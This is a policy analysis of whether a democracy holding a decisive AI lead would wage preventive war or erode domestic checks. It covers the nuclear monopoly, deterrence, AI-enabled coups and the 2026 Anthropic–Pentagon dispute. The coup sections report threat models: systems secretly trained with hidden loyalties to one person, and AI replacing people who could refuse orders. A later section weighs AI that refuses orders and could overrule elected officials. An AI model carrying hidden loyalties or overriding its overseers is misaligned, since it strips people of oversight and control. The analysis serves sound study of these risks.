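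Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, assumes instead that war permanently destroys a fraction *d* of what the winner gains. If both states care about the future almost as much as the present, the leader does better by attacking when its chance of winning would otherwise fall by more than *d* ÷ (1 − *d*) in one period. If war would destroy a fifth of the prize, a fall of more than 25 percentage points is enough. If it would destroy more than half, as a nuclear war might, no fall is large enough. The fall also has to be fast. A state that loses 50 points over 20 years loses only 2.5 a year, and may never do better by attacking than by waiting another year.

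The historical evidence partly supports the theory. The historian A. J. P. Taylor, whom Fearon quotes, thought that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Fearon is more cautious. German leaders in 1914 feared Russia's growing strength and took large risks as a result, but they seem to have hoped that Russia would back down. Levy, in *Preventive War*, adds that even a limited shift in power can provoke an attack if it crosses an important threshold, above all the acquisition of nuclear weapons.

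The calculation does not include elections or courts. A democracy could still differ from a dictatorship if its voters or officials treated starting a war as a cost in itself, which would raise *c*.

### The American nuclear monopoly

American leaders knew from the start that their monopoly on the bomb would end, though they disagreed about when. They responded first by offering to give the weapon up, on conditions. In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch, President Truman's representative, presented a plan to the UN's new Atomic Energy Commission. An international authority would control the world's uranium and own every plant that could make bomb material, and its inspectors could search for hidden plants. No member of the Security Council could veto the punishment of a country that broke the rules. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its own, but only once the system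 was working.

The Soviet Union proposed the reverse order, in which states would first ban the bomb and destroy their stocks within three months, then work out the controls. Moscow also refused to give up its veto. In December 1946 the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but Soviet opposition prevented its adoption.

Each government asked the other to trust it when the risk was greatest. Under Baruch's plan, Moscow would have had to open its territory and halt its programme while Washington still had bombs and could change its mind. Under the Soviet plan, Washington would have had to destroy its bombs and trust a closed country not to build any. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945 and might have rejected any terms. The American offer was unusual, since few states have proposed to hand their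 most powerful weapon to an international body, but it would have left the United States ahead until everyone else had complied.

The United States was not much more generous to Britain, its closest ally. British scientists had helped to build the bomb, and in 1944 Roosevelt promised Churchill that full collaboration would continue after the war. But in August 1946 Congress, most of whose members did not know about the promise, banned the sharing of nuclear secrets with any country. Britain then built its own bomb and tested it in 1952. Countries that expect to share in an American lead in AI have some reason for caution, because Congress's power to constrain a president includes the power to undo his promises to allies.

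#### The debate on preventive war

Some Americans wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it could build an atomic arsenal. Gentile (2000), in *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950*, found the idea widespread in the armed forces, though officers usually expressed it cryptically. In 1947 a board that evaluated the atomic tests at Bikini atoll advised the United States to redefine aggression so that it could strike an enemy preparing an atomic attack. The Joint Chiefs of Staff marked this advice for President Truman's attention. They called the matter a political decision and did not try to discredit the proposal.

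The public argument about preventive war came after the first Soviet nuclear test in August 1949. A year later Francis Matthews, the secretary of the navy, said in a speech that Americans should be willing to start "a war to compel cooperation for peace". General Orvil Anderson, the head of the Air War College, recommended a preventive war in an interview and lost his post for it.

Truman rejected the idea of preventive war. "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace," he wrote in his memoirs. Gentile warns that Truman was reading later ideas about deterrence back into the 1940s, when military planners thought mainly about winning a war. But Truman never ordered an attack, and preventive war never became official policy.

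One reason was that an attack might well have failed. The United States had nine atomic bombs in mid-1946 and about fifty in mid-1948, when only about thirty of its bombers could carry them. In 1949 the Harmon Report, a military study, estimated that bombing seventy Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industry but might make the population more willing to fight. According to the historian Holloway, the report concluded that such an attack would not defeat the Soviet Union. Meanwhile the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe. In terms of the earlier example, *p* was well below 0.95 and *c* was high.

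The other reason was moral. *Historical Trends on Preemption* (2008), a study for the Pentagon's internal think tank, the Office of Net Assessment, considers several explanations and concludes that the most important was probably a strong American aversion to starting wars. We cannot tell from the years of the monopoly whether this is right, because doubts about success also discouraged war.

The early 1950s are a better test. By 1953 the United States had more than a thousand atomic bombs, while the Soviet Union had perhaps a tenth as many and could reach most American cities only by sending bombers on one-way missions. That September President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that if the cost of an endless arms race became unbearable, the government might have to consider whether its duty to future generations was to "initiate war at the most propitious moment". Powell argues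 more generally that a state may prefer war if deterring a rival for ever would cost more than trying to remove the threat.

In *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988–89), the historian Marc Trachtenberg showed that such thinking was common among senior officials in these years. Eisenhower's government nevertheless ruled out preventive war in a policy paper of January 1955. This is better evidence of restraint than anything from the 1940s, but it is not conclusive, because the Soviet army still threatened Western Europe and even a few bombs on American cities would have done terrible damage.

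#### What the monopoly achieved

American leaders also tried to use the bomb as a bargaining tool, with little success. James Byrnes, Truman's secretary of state, hoped it would make the Soviet Union more accommodating at a conference in London in September 1945, but the Soviet delegation made no significant concessions. Moscow went on to install communist governments across Eastern Europe.

When Soviet forces blockaded West Berlin in 1948, Truman sent about sixty B-29 bombers, the type that had bombed Hiroshima, to Britain. None of them could carry an atomic bomb. The blockade ended the next year, mostly because an airlift kept the city supplied. A monopoly on a weapon gives a country little leverage if its rival doubts that the country will use the weapon.

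### American conduct after 1991

The collapse of the Soviet Union left the United States far ahead in conventional military power. Its lead was decisive against most countries but not against Russia, which kept thousands of nuclear weapons, or China, which had a few that could reach American cities.

The political scientist Nuno Monteiro expected a world with one superpower to be violent. In *Unrest Assured* (2011), he calculated that the United States had been at war for 13 of the 22 years since the end of the Cold War. He attributed this more to its position as the only superpower than to its character. A weak state that quarrels with the only superpower has no other great power to protect it. It can give in, or it can try to arm itself, perhaps with nuclear weapons, which gives the superpower a reason to attack before the weak state succeeds.

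The invasion of Iraq in 2003 fits this account well, although the weapons programme that Washington feared no longer existed. Fearon reads the 1991 war over Kuwait similarly. Control of the Gulf's oil would have given Iraq great bargaining power, even though Iraq was never going to invade the United States. The account fits less well with the bombing of Serbia in 1999, which was a response to Serbian attacks on Kosovo's Albanians, and the invasion of Afghanistan in 2001, which was a response to the attacks of 11 September. Neither opponent was about to become much stronger.

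John Ikenberry, another American political scientist, saw a tendency towards restraint. He argued in *After Victory* (2001) that a country that wins a great war can make its lead last longer by limiting how it uses its power. If it joins institutions that give weaker states a say, those states have less reason to fear it and combine against it. Democracies are better at this, in his view, because foreigners can follow their debates and lobby their governments.

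Much of what the United States did in the 1990s supports him. It kept its alliance with Western Europe and helped found the World Trade Organization, whose judges could rule against it. It also paid to secure and dismantle nuclear weapons in the former Soviet Union, when it could have tried to profit from the chaos there. And it let China grow, granting it permanent normal trade relations in 2000, which helped make a future rival much richer. China's nuclear weapons made attacking it dangerous, but the United States could still have refused to trade with it.

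Two decisions in 2003 show how far the restraint went. In March the United States invaded Iraq despite opposition from France and Germany and without the approval of the Security Council, which could only object. In December President Bush lifted his tariffs on imported steel after the World Trade Organization ruled against them. The WTO was able to change the policy because it could authorise retaliation, and the European Union was about to impose tariffs on more than $2 billion of American goods.

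Monteiro and Ikenberry mostly describe different relationships. Ikenberry draws his evidence from rich allies and trading partners, whose cooperation Washington wanted, while Monteiro draws his from weak opponents, whose cooperation Washington thought it didn't need. If technology makes allies less necessary, as Beckley expects, a country with a decisive lead in AI might start to treat Germany or Japan more as it has treated weak opponents.

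### Whether democracies wage preventive war

Randall Schweller argued in *Domestic Structure and Preventive War* (1992) that only undemocratic great powers had fought preventive wars against rising rivals. Declining democracies tended to make concessions to democratic rivals, as Britain did to the United States around 1900, and to form defensive alliances against undemocratic ones. American restraint towards the Soviet Union in the 1950s and China in the 1990s is consistent with his claim.

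However, the claim covers only contests between great powers. Israel, a democracy, attacked Egypt in 1956 partly because Egypt was about to absorb a large shipment of Soviet-bloc weapons. Levy counts the Israeli strikes on an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian nuclear facility in 2007 as preventive. The American war against Iraq in 2003 was also preventive, and the attack on Iran in 2026 was at least close to it. In the 1960s American officials discussed striking China's nuclear sites but decided against it.

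Critics also doubt that great powers provide enough cases to support a general rule. Few democracies have been great powers, and fewer have faced a rival about to overtake them. Most of those that did had other reasons to avoid war, such as allies within the enemy's reach.

The American aversion to preventive war has also weakened. In *Tailors to the Emperor*, Bacevich recalls that Kennedy promised in 1963 that the United States would never start a war, and that Reagan said much the same in 1983. Such promises are imperfect evidence of how the country acted, since it invaded Grenada seven months after Reagan's speech. But in 2002 President George W. Bush openly announced a policy that allowed preventive war. An essay on the American history site Bunk argues that Cold War leaders associated preventive war with Nazi Germany and imperial Japan, which had used the idea to justify their own attacks.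 If the aversion came from memories of the Second World War, it may disappear once the people who remember that war have died.

So democracies have been cautious about attacking strong rivals and much less cautious about attacking weak states. A country with a decisive lead in AI would, by definition, be much stronger than every other state. Iraq may therefore be a better guide to its behaviour than Schweller's great-power cases.

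### How long an AI lead would last

The American atomic monopoly lasted four years, and an AI lead might be much shorter. In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern asks people who want the United States to reach artificial general intelligence first what it would do with a one-year lead. The United States could hack its rivals' AI programmes, ask the UN to ban them and approve air strikes, license the technology to China, or just enjoy faster growth until China caught up. Gwern suspects that a government would choose whatever was easiest. Judging by the 1940s, that would mean proposing international control on its own terms and letting the lead run out when the rival refused.

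Permanently stopping every rival would take more force than that. The Office of Net Assessment study points out that the logic of non-proliferation is close to that of preventive war, because non-proliferation allows some states to have a weapon and forbids it to others. A government that meant to remain the only one with transformative AI would have to enforce its monopoly against anyone who tried to end it.

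Which side is tempted to attack depends on how AI progresses. If rivals can copy the leader's methods, the leader is the declining state in Fearon's sense and may want to act early. If a small lead grows because AI speeds up AI research, the rival is the one in decline and has the stronger reason to attack or sabotage the leader's projects, so a leading democracy could end up at war even if it never considered attacking anyone. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a forum essay that applies Fearon's theory, argues that there is a significant risk of war in the period before one state develops superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability.

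#### The gap between the United States and China

Graylin, a technology executive with 35 years' experience in the US and China, argues in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* (2026) that no lead would last long enough to be decisive. He writes that Chinese models were once 12 to 14 months behind the best American ones and are now two to three months behind, but he gives no source for these figures. The research organisation Epoch AI reported in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months.

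Graylin also notes that in April 2026 four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many companies' models, were Chinese. Much of that popularity comes from price, since he estimates that Chinese models cost about a tenth as much as their American competitors, so it does not show that they are equally capable.

Many comparisons measure the gap between the best closed models and the best open ones, whose weights anyone can download. This differs from the gap between countries, even though many leading open models are Chinese. American companies also publish open models, and some Chinese companies keep theirs closed, as ByteDance does with its chatbot Doubao. An open model also gives every government roughly the same capability, so a small gap between open and closed models would limit any country's lead, wherever the open model came from.

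None of these figures covers models that a company or government keeps to itself. A laboratory's private models could be many months ahead of its public products, and it would have most reason to conceal its lead when that lead became decisive. Computing power also matters, because it limits how many copies of a model a country can run at once. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in the large AI clusters it had identified, and China about 15 per cent. China could therefore build a model as good as the best American one and still run far fewer copies of it.

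Armed forces also take time to adopt new models. Graylin writes that the Pentagon can take more than 12 months to approve a model for classified work, and cites reports that it planned operations against Iran in 2026 with a model that was 20 months old. If China were seven months behind, it could have an equally good model before American forces were allowed to use the original. A government that believed it had a decisive weapon would presumably hurry, but it would then be risking a war on a system it had barely tested.

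Theft could shorten a lead further. Soviet spies in the Manhattan Project helped Stalin's scientists build their bomb sooner, and a model's weights are much easier to carry away than uranium. Graylin mentions reports that unauthorised people had gained access to Anthropic's Mythos model.

These points make a long and stable lead unlikely under present conditions. They are weaker evidence against a short lead that grows very quickly, because all the measurements come from a period when people still did most AI research. If AI took over that research, a seven-month gap could mean a much larger difference in capability than it does now.

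### Whether an AI lead could defeat nuclear forces

A lead in AI would be decisive against China or Russia only if it could neutralise their nuclear weapons. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon argues that it probably could not. The leading country would need either a first strike that destroyed almost every enemy weapon or a nearly perfect defence against those that survived.

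A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation. AI might greatly improve the search for targets, but the other side could respond with decoys, random movements and communications cut off from outside networks.

An attacker would need near-perfect reliability to destroy a large nuclear arsenal. China had about 600 nuclear warheads in 2025. If an attacker destroyed each one with 99 per cent reliability, about six would survive on average. For a 90 per cent chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need about 99.98 per cent reliability for each warhead. This rough calculation treats the warheads as independent targets. In practice many are stored together, which makes them easier to destroy, but a mistake about one submarine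 could leave a dozen warheads intact.

A perfect defence would be harder still. An enemy could overwhelm it with missiles that change course unpredictably, or avoid it by smuggling a bomb into a port. According to Kreps and colleagues, Russia seems to have decided to develop Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that no missile defence could stop, partly in response to American missile defences and America's withdrawal in 2002 from the treaty that limited them.

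Fearon concludes that the nuclear balance would probably survive even a large gap in AI. He points to North Korea, which has about 7 per cent of the American population and a tiny economy, yet is fairly safe from invasion because it has the bomb. He accepts that his conclusion would fail if AI could control people's minds or turn a country's generals without their knowledge. *Rethinking the Bomb (2019)* argues that the leading theories do not fully explain American leaders' choices about nuclear weapons, which is another reason for caution. During the Cold War, for example, both superpowers kept looking for ways to escape their vulnerability long after it was supposed to be inescapable.

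If Fearon is right, a democracy with a large AI lead would probably leave China's territory alone for the same reasons it does now. That would not protect the more than 180 countries without nuclear weapons. Some have an ally's promise of protection, but for many non-nuclear American allies that promise comes from the United States itself.

AI may also weaken the moral restraint that helped prevent war in the early 1950s. Truman and Eisenhower would have had to kill millions of people, whereas an AI system might cripple a rival's data centres or power grid without killing many people directly. When the United States and Israel reportedly used a computer worm called Stuxnet to wreck centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant in about 2009, few Americans thought of it as starting a war. A president could also keep such an attack secret from Congress and the public, whose objections are supposed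 to make a democracy more careful.

Officials in Beijing who found unknown software in their military networks might not be able to tell whether it was there to spy, to slow down an AI project or to disable their missiles before an attack. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that stability depends on what leaders believe a technology can do, regardless of what it can actually do. A government that thought it was about to lose its nuclear deterrent would have the same reason to strike first even if it was wrong.

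## How a decisive lead would change a democracy at home

A president who could hide a cyberattack from Congress would escape one constraint on the executive. A decisive lead in AI might weaken many others, because most depend on people who can refuse to carry out orders. The lead could therefore undermine the assumption that a trustworthy state would stay trustworthy.

### The power to refuse

A head of government needs soldiers to use force, officials to run the state and taxpayers to pay for both. Even dictators depend on such people, and Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that advanced AI could end that dependence. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

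1. A leader who wants to break the law needs many people to help.
2. Some of them may refuse, stall or go to the press. The leader knows this and often does not try.
3. AI systems take over work that soldiers, analysts and clerks used to do.
4. The leader needs fewer people and can more easily replace those who refuse.
5. The constitution and the courts are still there, but fewer people are in a position to make the leader obey them.

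On 3 December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. A special forces commander later testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag lawmakers out of the chamber and that he had not complied. Yoon denied giving the order. That night 190 lawmakers got in and voted unanimously to end martial law, and Yoon lifted it within hours. Machines that obeyed such an order might have emptied the chamber before lawmakers could vote.

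Officials can stall a leader too. In 1972 President Nixon's staff gave the head of the US tax service a list of political opponents to investigate, and he locked it in a safe. But refusal does not always work. When Nixon wanted to dismiss the prosecutor investigating him in 1973, the attorney general and his deputy resigned, and the next official in line dismissed the prosecutor the same evening.

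Oil states are roughly comparable to a government that doesn't need taxpayers' money. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that countries that relied on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this a decade later, after following individual countries over a much longer period. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it remained one. But its government still needed Norwegian police, judges and soldiers, and advanced AI might replace many of them.

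A plot with fewer participants is also easier to hide. Suppose each participant has a 1 in 200 chance of exposing it. A plan that needs 1,000 people then has a less than 1 per cent chance (0.995^1000) of staying secret. If AI cut that number to 20, the chance would be about 90 per cent. The 1 in 200 figure is invented and probably too high for intelligence work, since many people knew about the National Security Agency's phone records programme for years before Edward Snowden leaked it.

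Soldiers judge an order individually, so some may refuse while others obey. Copies of one AI model will usually all obey or all refuse, and whoever controls the model's training largely decides which they do.

People's power to refuse would probably decline gradually. If constraints on the government had a constant 1 per cent risk of failing each year, they would have a 90 per cent chance of lasting ten years, but if the risk rose from 1 per cent by one point a year as AI took over more work, the chance would be about 57 per cent. Some people would stay indispensable for a long time because they repair drones, run power stations or make chips. A government that relied on 500 engineers would be vulnerable to a strike by them, but it could pay and watch 500 people, and select them for loyalty, much more easily than it could an army.

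### AI-enabled coups

Davidson and colleagues think a small group, or even one person, could seize power in an established democracy using AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyberattack. According to Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, a summary of their report, the people most likely to try are leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials.

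They describe three ways AI would raise the risk. An AI workforce that replaced soldiers and officials could be loyal only to the person at the top of an institution. Someone could secretly train a widely used system to serve them while it appeared to serve everybody. Or a few senior people in a company or government could keep the most capable systems to themselves and build their power until they were ready to act.

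A leader who already holds office might not need anything that looked like a coup. In an interview with Wiblin (2025), *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power*, Davidson also discussed elected leaders who use AI to dismantle checks and balances. This may be the most realistic danger for a democracy with a decisive lead, because the leader would already command the armed forces and could present each step as lawful, whereas private plotters would have to build a force without the state noticing.

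To reduce these risks, Davidson and colleagues propose that AI projects write and enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties and share their best models with several parties. They also propose that governments adopt principles for their own use of AI, oversee the leading projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. Most of these measures would again put someone in a position to refuse. But the measures should also restrain heads of state, so oversight by the executive alone would add little.

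Nobody has yet carried out a coup of this kind, and the case for expecting one rests on reasoning about AI systems more capable than today's.

### What might preserve the constraints

Such conduct would be illegal, but the law would deter it less if software replaced soldiers. The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878, for example, generally forbids using the US Army for policing unless Congress or the Constitution allows it. Fear of prosecution, which gives soldiers a reason to refuse an unlawful order, would not restrain software. The law could still deter the person giving the order, though less so if that person is the president. In 2024 the US Supreme Court gave presidents absolute immunity from prosecution for using their core constitutional powers, and at least presumptive immunity for other official acts.

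Federalism is a stronger obstacle, because an American president does not control most of the people who govern the country. The United States has roughly 18,000 police agencies, nearly all state or local, and the states also run elections and collect their own taxes. In December 2025 the Supreme Court left in place an order that stopped President Trump from deploying the National Guard in Illinois against the governor's wishes. But states might buy their AI from the same few companies as the federal government, and Washington could perhaps cut them off. Independent police forces would be a weaker check if their analysis, communications and vehicles ran on systems that somebody else controlled.

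Competition between developers would also make it harder for one group to monopolise the best AI. If five companies have similar models, outsiders can use one model to look for hidden loyalties in another. But competition also makes it easier for a government to find a less scrupulous supplier if one company refuses its request. And competition might not last, because one company could pull far ahead or the government could merge the leading projects to beat China.

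The most interesting safeguard is AI that refuses unlawful orders. Such a system could be more dependable than a conscript, who might obey out of fear for his family, and every copy would refuse. But someone has to decide what counts as unlawful, often within seconds and with incomplete information. A mistaken refusal could get soldiers killed, and a system that often overruled elected officials would also endanger democracy. The government would also have to accept a model with such limits, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026 gives some reason to doubt that it would.

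### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) show that the Pentagon trusted Anthropic, Claude's maker, for some time. It cleared the company for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 gave it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms always forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without human control.

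That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its limits and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told the company that its concerns were "understandable" but that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over his department. He set a deadline of 5 p.m. on 27 February.

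Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the government direct private industry, to make the company provide Claude without restrictions. He was threatening to treat Anthropic either as a danger to national security or as indispensable. At 3:47 p.m. on the day of the deadline, with more than an hour left, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk on 3 March.

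#### The Pentagon's argument

The Pentagon's main argument is that voters can elect and remove the president and Congress, but not Dario Amodei. CGTN (2026) reported in April that Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said control of military operations belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company". Congress still sets the limits under a contract for all lawful uses. Defenders of such a contract can say that if surveillance law is out of date, the remedy is to persuade Congress to change it, not to let a company impose stricter rules through its terms of service.

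A supplier's veto would also be more powerful in AI than in most industries. A company that sells rifles has no say over them after delivery, but an AI company could impose new conditions on an army once thousands of its people had come to depend on one model for planning, intelligence and logistics. Davidson and colleagues also count the leaders of AI projects among the people who might seize power, so shifting authority from a president to a chief executive would not obviously make anyone safer.

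A model that might refuse in the middle of an operation is also a practical problem. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but objects to a vendor of critical software keeping control over lawful military uses. According to Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, told CNBC in November that the people in his supply chain are weapons developers, and that a product they cannot use for weapons development is a risk to that supply chain.

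#### Anthropic's argument

Anthropic argued partly that Claude was not reliable enough. Amodei told Michael by email that Claude could not yet conduct lethal autonomous warfare dependably and that mistakes could be grave. A manufacturer usually knows more than its customer about how its product fails, but the reliability argument would weaken as the models improved.

On surveillance, Amodei wrote that AI changes what is possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". American agencies can buy some personal data, including phone locations, from commercial brokers without a warrant. A human staff could never study all of it, but an AI system might combine it into a profile of nearly everyone. The law would permit much of this because it was not possible when Congress wrote the law. The government would no longer need thousands of analysts, which is the same loss of a practical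 constraint that Davidson and colleagues fear.

Anthropic also denied that it wanted to command anything. In a public statement on 26 February, Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and said that the company had never objected to a particular operation. The limits were only contractual, and Anthropic could neither enforce them technically nor see how the Pentagon used the model. Amodei also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

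Some of the facts remain in dispute. Michael said that Anthropic's terms also ruled out weapons development and battlefield management, a much broader ban than the two uses in the court record. The government presented evidence that Anthropic had said a possible operation would breach its terms, which is hard to reconcile with Amodei's statement.

The Pentagon is right that suppliers should not direct military operations, but that does not justify punishing a supplier that offers to leave. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, accepted that the department could choose any AI vendor it liked. The Pentagon's democratic argument also assumes that Congress, the courts and elections can still constrain the president, and a decisive lead would put that in doubt. Anthropic's refusal would have been a weak safeguard in any case, because Hegseth had other suppliers who did not object.

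#### The two court cases

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had designated it a supply chain risk under two laws. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the laws define that term differently.

| | California | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
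| Who must pose the risk | An adversary | Any person |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the Pentagon, 25 September, by two votes to one |
| Effect | Permanent injunction against the broader measures | Pentagon may exclude Anthropic from its contracts |

In California, Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond. She noted that the only official justification was a four-page memorandum written after two of the three actions it was supposed to justify. Right after the designation, the department had told Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a contract, which she thought was inconsistent with any real fear of sabotage.

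The appeals court in Washington asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable and resolved unclear points of law in the government's favour, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The majority relied partly on an incident in which Claude had refused researchers' questions at another agency. Lin had found that, in the same incident, the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. The majority also thought it reasonable to fear that a refusal during an operation could lead to deaths. The dissenting judge thought this law, too, required malicious intent.

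Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that by then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter Claude after the Pentagon installed it. The majority found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. Every developer trains its own models, so the same reasoning could apply to many other companies. It could also make models with built-in refusals harder to sell to the Pentagon, although such refusals are one of the few proposed replacements for a soldier's conscience.

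Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October. Seventeen former security officials, including Avril Haines, a former director of national intelligence, supported the request. They warned that the ruling would let any administration punish a company that fell out of favour (MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no broad legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). As of 20 November, the court had not decided. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to take the case because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

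The Pentagon's conduct was inconsistent. It used Anthropic's models in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed, according to Freedom Bunker. In November Michael said the Pentagon was not using Claude for war or for the tasks Anthropic had refused.

### Who directs AI policy in the White House

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies, including Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding". *What’s In A Name?* (Arnold & Porter, 2026) adds that voluntary promises can in time affect what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign.

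At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire external auditors by the end of the year. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum standards for internal controls and will aim to have independent board committees to review their compliance (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026)). These controls include watching for models that get into computer systems in unexpected ways, which helps guard against accidents and AI that escapes control. But none of the published commitments limits how the government may use the models.

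On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with Michael, Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, according to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026). The force reports to Trump and his chief of staff. It has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to assess AI's risks and opportunities and recommend a role for the federal government (Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026)).

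Clayton is a former Wall Street lawyer and financial regulator with no background in technology. His predecessor, David Sacks, still advises Trump, as does Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang (Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task* (2026)). Clayton opposes a pause in AI development and thinks that "the risk of not being first is high". He compares his approach to aviation, where he says the government promoted flying and safety together (Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*).

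There is a good case for one coordinator, because after a serious cyberattack agencies need to know quickly who is in charge, and Congress needs to know whom to question later. But everyone on the force belongs to the executive, so it provides little of the independent oversight that Davidson and colleagues recommend. Michael's position is particularly awkward because he negotiated with Anthropic and wrote the memorandum that justified its designation, and he now helps lead the body that deals with AI companies for the government.

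Michael also oversees Project Meridian, a Pentagon panel that advises on future military technology. Its leaders include Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with Anthropic, and Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons company Anduril. Three watchdog groups sued on 2 November, saying that the panel broke a law requiring public meetings and balanced membership. IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* (2026) reports that on 23 November Judge Amy Berman Jackson called the panel's work "entirely opaque and closed to the public" and ordered the Pentagon to preserve its records. She had not yet ruled on whether the panel was legal.

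### What Congress and the courts can check

Congress could settle much of the Anthropic dispute by passing a law that limits mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. That would answer the Pentagon's objection, because elected representatives would set the limits, and it would protect Americans whichever company supplied the model. A president could veto such a law, but Congress could attach it to the annual defence bill. When Trump vetoed that bill in December 2020, Congress overrode him by the necessary two-thirds majorities.

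The incoming Congress has more reason than the last one to use its powers. According to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), the Democratic majorities elected in November are likely to investigate what AI companies have been doing. Committees can demand documents from Clayton's task force and call its members to testify, though a president can claim that advice to him is confidential. Investigators who know little about AI may struggle to ask the right questions.

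Congress also checks the president through its control of money. The Constitution forbids it to fund an army for more than two years at a time, so a president who wants to keep his troops has to keep asking Congress for money. This works because soldiers need pay and food every month. Once the government has built data centres and drones, it can run them with far fewer people, and a president might keep using them for some time after Congress stopped the money. The check would weaken but not disappear, because electricity and spare parts still cost money.

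Judges can act quickly. Lin blocked Anthropic's designation on 26 March, 23 days after Hegseth signed it, although her final ruling took five more months. But Anthropic knew what the government had done and could afford to fight it. A person under secret surveillance usually has neither advantage. In February 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law because the people who sued could not prove that the government had collected their messages. Snowden's leaks about government surveillance began four months later. If AI did the collecting and the analysis, there might be nobody in a position to leak the evidence.

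Judges also defer to the executive on national security, as in the Washington ruling. The majority agreed that the Pentagon had skipped steps the law required before a designation, but considered the error harmless. And judges need other people to enforce their decisions. An official who ignores an order risks being held in contempt, but the marshals who would make an arrest work for the Justice Department, and the president can dismiss the attorney general who runs it.

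## Who should control transformative AI

Congress and the courts can restrain a president only if other people carry out their decisions, and AI may replace many of those people. Anyone who doubts that these constraints would hold after someone gains a decisive lead in AI has reason to want control divided before then. The main proposals fall under six arrangements, each of which requires trusting different people.

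| Arrangement | Whom others have to trust | How much | Most likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| One state | Its present and future governments | Almost completely | The holder abuses its lead, or a rival attacks first |
| Coalition of democracies | Mainly its strongest member | A great deal | The strongest member overrides its partners |
| Rival states that deter one another | Each side's spies and leaders | Little in their motives, much in their judgement | One side misses a project, or attacks by mistake |
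| International body | Inspectors, and the states that act on their findings | Moderately | Deadlock, or a hidden project |
| Private firms under law | Regulators, and the government above them | A great deal | Weak rules, or a government that takes over the firms |
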